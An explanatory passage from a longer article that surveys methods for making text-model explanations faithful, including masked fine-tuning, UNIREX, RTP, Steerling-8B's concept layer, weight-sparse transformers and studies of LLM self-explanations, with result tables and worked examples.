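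In *masked fine-tuning*, half of the texts in each training batch stay intact, which preserves the model's normal performance. For each of the other texts, the procedure draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks each word with that probability. If the rate for the festival review is 30%, about four of its fourteen words become mask tokens, and the model predicts the label from the rest.

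Drawing a new rate for each text ensures that the model trains on short fragments, which Jethani and colleagues' predictor almost never receives. For a 145-word beer review, every number of visible words from 0 to 145 is equally likely, so 16 out of 146 masked texts, or 11%, have 15 visible words or fewer.

#### Accuracy and training costs

Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on 16 datasets, using five random seeds throughout. The tasks included judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes, recognising paraphrases and answering questions. On full texts, masked fine-tuning performed at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly better on some tasks. The smaller model scored 94% on SST-2, 95% on IMDB and 80% on a set of yes-or-no questions.

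The models were harder to train, needing up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial question-answering tasks, training the larger model was sometimes unstable, in up to three of five runs. On the smallest dataset, with 200 training texts, the smaller model averaged 65%, but the confidence interval ran from about 17% to 83%, so the finding that accuracy did not suffer means little for that dataset.

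#### Are the masked texts still unfamiliar?

When every word in a text is masked, only its length remains, so a model should do about as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, and models with masked fine-tuning matched it.

Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test that compares the model's internal values on a masked text with those on validation texts. After masked fine-tuning, the test found no sign of unfamiliar inputs, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. They point out that failing to find a difference can never prove that the inputs are familiar.

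#### Which explanations were faithful

To evaluate an explanation method, the researchers mask the highest-scoring words in a text, for example the top 10%. They then recompute the scores, mask the next 10%, and continue until every word is masked. A faithful method should lower the model's performance faster than random masking does. The faithfulness score is the area between the two performance curves, as a percentage of the area for an ideal method that removes all useful information in the first step. A method that does no better than random masking scores 0.

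Signed methods distinguish words that support the predicted label from words that count against it, while unsigned methods measure only how much a word matters. A signed method can score above 100 because masking only the supporting words can push the model towards the wrong label, which lowers performance more than removing all the information would.

| Explanation method | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | bAbI-2 (artificial question answering) |
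|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Input × gradient, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Beam search tries masking the words in many different orders and keeps the orders that affect the prediction most. Its high scores are unsurprising because it optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. It is also too slow for long texts such as IMDB reviews. Signed leave-one-out scores nearly as well and takes much less computation. On SST-2, signed input × gradient was less faithful than a random ranking, so masked fine-tuning doesn't make every explanation of a model faithful, but it does help people find out which ones are.

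Madsen and colleagues believe that this training also makes some explanations more faithful. On SST-2, unsigned integrated gradients scored 45.3, compared with 32.9 in earlier work that retrained the model after each round of masking, as in ROAR. But the two scores come from different models and procedures. The obvious comparison would be with the same RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't make it because they consider the masking test invalid for such a model.

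### Fitting the model to its rationales

Training can also reward faithfulness directly. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a task model, which predicts from the full text, together with an extractor, which scores the words. The highest-scoring words form the rationale r. The two parts minimise

prediction loss + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × plausibility loss

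where the constants set how much each goal matters. The plausibility loss is low when the extractor's scores agree with words that people marked. For the other two, let L(t) be the task model's loss on a text t, which is −log of the probability it gives the true label. Then

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, L(x) − L(x without r)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, L(r) − L(x)) + m

The margin m stops training from pursuing either goal without limit.

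With "acting is superb" as the rationale for the festival review, the probability of "positive" is 0.92 for the full review and 0.85 without the rationale. The losses are 0.08 and 0.16, so with an invented margin of 0.5, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.42. That loss reaches zero only when the probability without the rationale falls to about 0.56. Training therefore pushes the task model to give "positive" a lower probability when the praise is missing, which here means relying less on "festival". UNIREX makes the rationale more faithful partly by changing the model to rely more on it.

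When the extractor and the task model are separate networks, the extractor learns only from the human marks. Picking the top-scoring words is a discrete step that blocks the gradient, so the comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses can train only the task model, which learns to depend on the words the extractor picks. In another version, the two parts share an encoder, which learns from all the losses.

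These are the results for film-review sentences, averaged over three runs. The match with human marks runs from 0 to 100.

| Model and explanation | Accuracy | Match with human marks | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, integrated gradients with 3 steps | 93.8 | 49.9 | 0.258 | 0.119 |
| Ordinary model, integrated gradients with 1,000 steps | 93.8 | 58.6 | 0.195 | 0.278 |
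| UNIREX, separate networks | 93.8 | 85.8 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 93.7 | 82.6 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

UNIREX kept its accuracy, and its rationales matched the human marks far better, as expected, since it was the only method in the table trained on such marks. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. UNIREX was trained on the same two measures that the table reports, and the ordinary model wasn't. Edin and colleagues showed that raw scores from different models are not comparable. When UNIREX used separate networks, its comprehensiveness varied by about 0.09 between runs, which is more than its lead over integrated gradients with 1,000 steps.

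Chan and colleagues report that the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest competing method by an average of 32.9% across five datasets. This figure is based on a composite score that averages accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility, after rescaling each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. Comparing a different set of methods would therefore change the figure. On faithfulness alone, the best versions of UNIREX were only moderately good. The select-then-predict models FRESH and A2R scored high on faithfulness but low on accuracy.

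A side experiment by Chan and colleagues suggests that a model can adapt to arbitrary rationales. Instead of using an extractor, they supplied fixed sets of words and trained the task model to be faithful to them. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 with the words that people had marked and 0.242 with the words they had not marked, and accuracy was above 93% in both cases. The marked words did better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.249 against 0.357. Without scores for the same words on an ordinary model, we can't tell how much the training contributed, but a model trained this way can score well on comprehensiveness without a sensible rationale.

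### Fitting the rationales to the model

Brinner and Zarrieß take the opposite approach with their rationalized transformer predictor (RTP). They train the rationales to explain the classifier but avoid training the classifier on them.

RTP is a single network that reads the full text once and outputs a label, along with a mask for each possible label. It learns to predict labels from unaltered texts, as an ordinary classifier does. To train a mask, it also reads two altered versions of the text, each blended with padding as in Brinner and Zarrieß's earlier search for the best mask. One version keeps what the mask selects, and the other keeps the rest. The loss is low when the network predicts the true label from the first version but not from the second. This step treats the network that classifies the altered texts as fixed, so training can lower the loss by producing better masks but not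 by getting better at classifying fragments.

The earlier search had to start afresh for every text, whereas RTP learns from many texts how to produce a mask immediately. It also borrows a formula that favours whole phrases, in which each word affects the mask values of its neighbours. A word with weight w and spread σ contributes

w × exp(−distance² / σ)

to a word at a given distance. A standard function then turns each word's total into a value between 0 and 1. If "superb" has a weight of 3 and a spread of 4, and no other word contributes anything, the mask values are 0.95 for "superb", 0.91 for "is" and 0.75 for "acting".

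Brinner and Zarrieß tested RTP on film reviews and on INAS, a collection of 954 titles and abstracts from papers on invasive species. The task there is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. In this table, lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better:

| Method | INAS: F1 | INAS: sufficiency | INAS: comprehensiveness | Films: F1 | Films: sufficiency | Films: comprehensiveness |
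|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, optimized mask | 0.776 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| Ordinary classifier, Shapley sampling | 0.776 | −0.012 | 0.587 | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.753 | −0.052 | 0.367 | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Design with a complement predictor | 0.703 | 0.017 | 0.472 | 0.955 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| RTP | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.697 | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

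RTP classified texts as well as the ordinary model did, while both select-then-predict designs lost accuracy. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute RTP's small lead to chance variation between training runs. This is plausible, since a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about two of the roughly 200 film reviews in the test set.

Of the methods in the table, RTP has the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets but the worst sufficiency on INAS. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that selecting a few telling words scattered across a text is the easiest way to get good sufficiency, whereas RTP tends to select phrases. Its lead in comprehensiveness is hard to interpret because the post hoc methods explained a different classifier. Running Shapley sampling on RTP's predictions would have been a fairer test.

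RTP's rationales also matched human marks better than the optimized masks did, with a word-level F1 of 0.466 against 0.404 on film reviews. But a separate network trained to imitate the optimized masks reached 0.460 without any change to the ordinary classifier. Most of the gain in plausibility therefore seems to come from learning on many texts, and little from joint training.

The classifier in RTP never learns from altered texts, which protects its accuracy but leaves the out-of-distribution problem unsolved. A mask can still score well because the network reacts strangely to a half-blended text. Brinner and Zarrieß expect this to happen less often than with a separate search for each text, since these reactions tend to differ between texts and training on many texts should average them out. They don't claim that the masks fully describe the model's reasoning, and they note that training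 takes longer.

### The explanation belongs to the new model

Each of these methods produces a model with new parameters. The explanations apply to that model, but not necessarily to the model the developer started from or the one that ordinary training would have produced.

In the two-cue collection, the original f uses the star rating and ignores "dull". Suppose a developer continues its training with masked fine-tuning. On average, one in twelve of the masked negative reviews shows "dull" but hides both words of "two stars", so the model has to learn that "dull" indicates a negative review to label them correctly. The fine-tuned model still labels every full review correctly, as f did, but "dull" alone is now enough for it to output "negative". Someone who took "dull" as an explanation of f's output would be wrong, and comparing the two models' accuracy on full reviews would not reveal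 the mistake.

Even RTP's classifier can differ from one trained without masks. The same network predicts both the label and the masks, so training on the mask losses also changes the layers that the label depends on.

Vafa and colleagues' experiments show that training with word dropout can change a model's rationales. On the passages with distracting asides, GPT-2's greedy rationales averaged 13.1 tokens before this training and 7.1 afterwards. The lengths alone don't establish whether the model simply became better at handling fragments or came to rely on different words.

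None of this matters much if an organisation uses the new model, because the explanations then concern the model that makes the decisions. Madsen and colleagues designed their method for this situation, and they acknowledge that developers have to plan for the method before they train the model. The method does not help someone who wants to dispute a decision that an older model has made, or a researcher who studies a model that only its owner can retrain.

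## The same trade-off in large language models

Almost all the models so far have been classifiers, but large language models generate text, usually one token at a time. Selecting words before prediction is much harder in this setting, so designers of interpretable language models usually constrain something else.

### Why word selection does not carry over

Suppose a language model reads the festival review and writes the summary "Superb acting, slow start". Each word is a separate prediction and needs its own rationale. "Superb" might come from "the acting is superb", and "slow" from "the first hour drags". Hong and Roth (2026) point out in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that extending attribution methods to such models is less straightforward because the output is a sequence instead of a label.

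A select-then-predict version of a large language model would need a new mask for every word it writes. It would also face the problem that led Vafa and colleagues to greedy rationalization. The model's stored vector for "drags" may already contain information from "festival", in which case blocking "festival" when the model writes "slow" would not remove that information.

Recomputing everything from the selected words would solve this, but it would take far more computation. With a prompt of 1,000 words and an answer of 200, an ordinary model processes about 1,200 words. A predictor that starts afresh for every output word and reads 20% of the context each time processes about 44,000, not counting the selector's work. Words the model has already written can also carry influence from outside the rationale. If the rationale for "slow" includes the model's earlier word "superb", then anything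 that led the model to write "superb" also affects "slow", even if it is missing from the rationale.

Gao and colleagues' survey of interpretable designs describes five other principles, none of which limits the words the model reads. Designers can build a model from functions that people can inspect, tie its internal variables to named concepts, split its representations into separate parts, send each input through specialised modules, or make most of its connections inactive.

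Designs based on named concepts involve the same trade-off as word selection. In a *hard concept bottleneck*, the model computes a score for each concept and predicts from those scores alone. Accuracy often suffers because the concepts don't cover everything relevant. A *hybrid* bottleneck adds a side channel for the remaining information, which improves accuracy but lets part of the prediction bypass the explanation.

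### A language model with a concept layer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies a hybrid design at a much larger scale than earlier work. It describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. The company used other language models to tag a sample of texts and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from "sports" to "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". A smaller model then labelled the training texts with these concepts.

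An ordinary language model turns its input into a vector h. It then computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible output token y by multiplying h by that token's weights, W(y). Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so every logit splits the same way:

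logit(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

In an invented example, the logit for "superb" is 9.0. A concept for praise contributes 3.0, one for film 1.5, the unnamed concepts 3.3 and the remainder 1.2. If we remove the praise concept and hold everything else fixed, the logit falls by exactly 3.0.

The split is exact whatever k and u contain, because ε is defined as the remainder. We could split any language model's vector along arbitrary directions and the parts would still add up to the original. The explanation is useful only if the concepts account for most of the prediction and mean what their names suggest, which depends on training.

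Guide Labs therefore trained the model to activate the right concepts and randomly dropped parts of ε to make the model rely on ε less. Before instruction tuning, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the logits on average. In the invented example, the share is (4.5 + 3.3) / 9.0, or about 87%. This measure includes the unnamed concepts, so a high value doesn't mean that people can read most of the explanation.

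Removing the remainder ε would force every prediction through the concepts. Guide Labs tried this on a smaller model and found that the model lost too much capability, so they kept ε. They faced the same choice as the designer of a select-then-predict model, and gave up part of the guarantee to preserve performance.

The concept names are fairly good but not always reliable. Guide Labs showed people lists of words typical of a concept and asked how well different names fitted. Names from the library scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written, although this test covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, people rated the word list as incoherent or noisy in 17% of responses.

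A name can also be incomplete. In a hypothetical example from Guide Labs, a variable named "sports" also encodes information about gender. Its contribution to the logit would be numerically correct, but a reader would not realise that gender was involved. This is similar to a Trojan explanation, except that a concept, rather than a mask, carries the hidden information.

#### The part that stays opaque

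The concept layer contains about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Nearly all the rest belong to the network that reads the text and computes h, which is as opaque as an ordinary language model's. Its role is similar to a selector's. We can see that "praise" raised the logit for "superb", but not how the network got from the review to "praise". Guide Labs explicitly states that it does not claim people can understand the whole model.

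Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, with a mask token as the baseline, to connect the output to words in the input. Steerling-8B learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so its training already included inputs with masked words. This extends the idea behind masked fine-tuning to all of training. During instruction tuning, Guide Labs masked words in the users' messages as well as in the answers, so that the model would be trained on masked prompts too. However, integrated gradients also runs the model on blends of a mask token and a real word, which never occur in training. The word scores therefore lack the exactness of the concept layer.

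#### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer worsens prediction, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. They used both ordinary next-token prediction and Steerling-8B's masked design. The table, calculated from their fitted curves, shows how much the best achievable loss (a measure of prediction error) fell with each tenfold increase in computing power.

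| Design | Without concept layer | With concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Steerling-8B's design | 11.5% | 15.3% |

The models with the concept layer did not fall further behind as computing power increased. Guide Labs concludes that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. But it also thinks the faster improvement in the right-hand column is partly an artefact. Every model had the same concept library, which took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and probably made them unusually weak. Their weakness makes later progress look faster and could hide a performance gap that grows slowly.

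On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 points. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Steerling-8B was about 11% below their mean of 57.8, which roughly matches Guide Labs' figure of 10%.

The gap was larger after instruction tuning. On six benchmarks, some of them different from those in the earlier comparison, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, which is 26% lower than the average of 45.4 for five comparable models. Neither comparison isolates the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their training data, computing power and architecture. A version of Steerling-8B without the concept layer would be a better comparison.

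### Can a sparse model explain a dense one?

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead constrained the connections inside language models. (This is a different Gao from the author of the survey.) In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

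They then searched for the smallest part of each model, or *circuit*, that could still perform a simple task. Like word selection, the search learns a mask of zeros and ones, but it applies the mask to the model's internal units. It replaces each masked unit's value with that unit's average. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models with the same overall loss.

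One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits alone preserved performance, and removing them severely damaged it. These tests correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

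Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. The model detects whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did make more mistakes on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds explanations for a substantial share of individual nonzero weights, which is not possible to the same extent in dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so they also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model.

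A separately trained sparse model might work differently from the dense one, just as a select-then-predict model may use different words from f. The researchers therefore trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' internal values at each stage of processing. Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's outputs.

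They tested this on two tasks, using one dense model with four layers and a different sparse model for each task. In the first, they gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed a unit in the sparse model as if the mark had been single, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In the second, they changed a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to output a colon, but the effect was weaker.

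This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, because the researchers intervened in the dense model itself and showed that they can use a distinction found in the sparse model to influence it. The intervention does not show that the dense model computes the distinction in the same steps, or that it normally depends on the part they changed. To test that, they would also need to remove the corresponding parts of the dense model and check whether it fails at the task. They chose the units by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

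### Asking a model which words mattered

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask it for one. The model may list words from the text or write its own explanation, but nothing in its architecture ensures that either reflects the computation that produced its answer.

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2026) asked four open models to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences, look for signs of forced labour in news articles and check claims about climate change. In the first two tasks, if a model answered correctly, they asked it which words supported its answer. For most models, the chosen words agreed moderately with those people had marked in the English film sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

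They tested faithfulness by altering words in the input and measuring the effect on the model's decision. They concluded that the models' own selections were faithful, while gradient-based post hoc methods tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens. By contrast, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that words obtained by prompting were less faithful than words chosen by attribution methods.

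One likely reason for the disagreement is that Fayyaz and colleagues included texts that the models had misclassified. When a model answers correctly, it has often used the same words a sensible reader would choose. It may still name sensible words after a wrong answer, even though something else caused the mistake. Leaving out wrong answers can therefore make self-explanations look more faithful. This matters especially for the forced-labour task, where the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.79. The two studies also used different models, tasks and attribution methods, so the wrong answers may not explain the whole disagreement.

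### Whose explanation is it?

Explanations that a model writes freely are harder to test by deleting words. Researchers can instead check whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed an observer a model's answer to one question and asked it to predict the model's answer to a similar one, with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

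gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. The observers were five language models, including at least three of the 18. In most datasets, each pair consisted of real records that differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%.

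An explanation could help by giving useful information about heart disease, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
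| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was always better than another model's, but the other model's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on anything specific to the model that gave the answer.

Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. Their observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved the predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved predictions of Mistral's and Qwen's answers by an average of 18.2 points.

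The part specific to Llama is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because the models being predicted also changed. Mistral's and Qwen's own reasoning improved predictions of their answers by an average of only 20.3 points. Llama's reasoning provided about 90% of that benefit, which is close to what Mayne and colleagues found.

The form of the explanation made a larger difference. Telling the observer which single word mattered most changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 points, while identifying the most important sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 2.8 to 4.5 points. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from revealing the answer. In one example, the second question asks when an office was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage doesn't mention that office.

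#### What prediction can reveal about causes

Explanations that are useful on average can still be badly wrong in a particular case. Mayne and colleagues found that about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

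Such contradictions show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but successful predictions don't show that it identifies the cause. In the two-cue collection of film reviews, an explanation that names "dull" would let an observer predict every output of f, although f uses only the star rating. A review containing both "dull" and "five stars" would reveal the mistake, but the collection has no such review. Mayne and colleagues mostly use real records because invented ones can be implausible, but this means their test can't separate features that always occur together.

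Some researchers interpret the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that it has privileged knowledge of itself. But the same training may instead have shaped both its answers and its explanations. A model that learned to treat age as a major risk factor for heart disease may rely on age when it answers and also mention age when asked to explain, without observing its own computation. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to change the model's internal use of age and check whether its explanation changes too.
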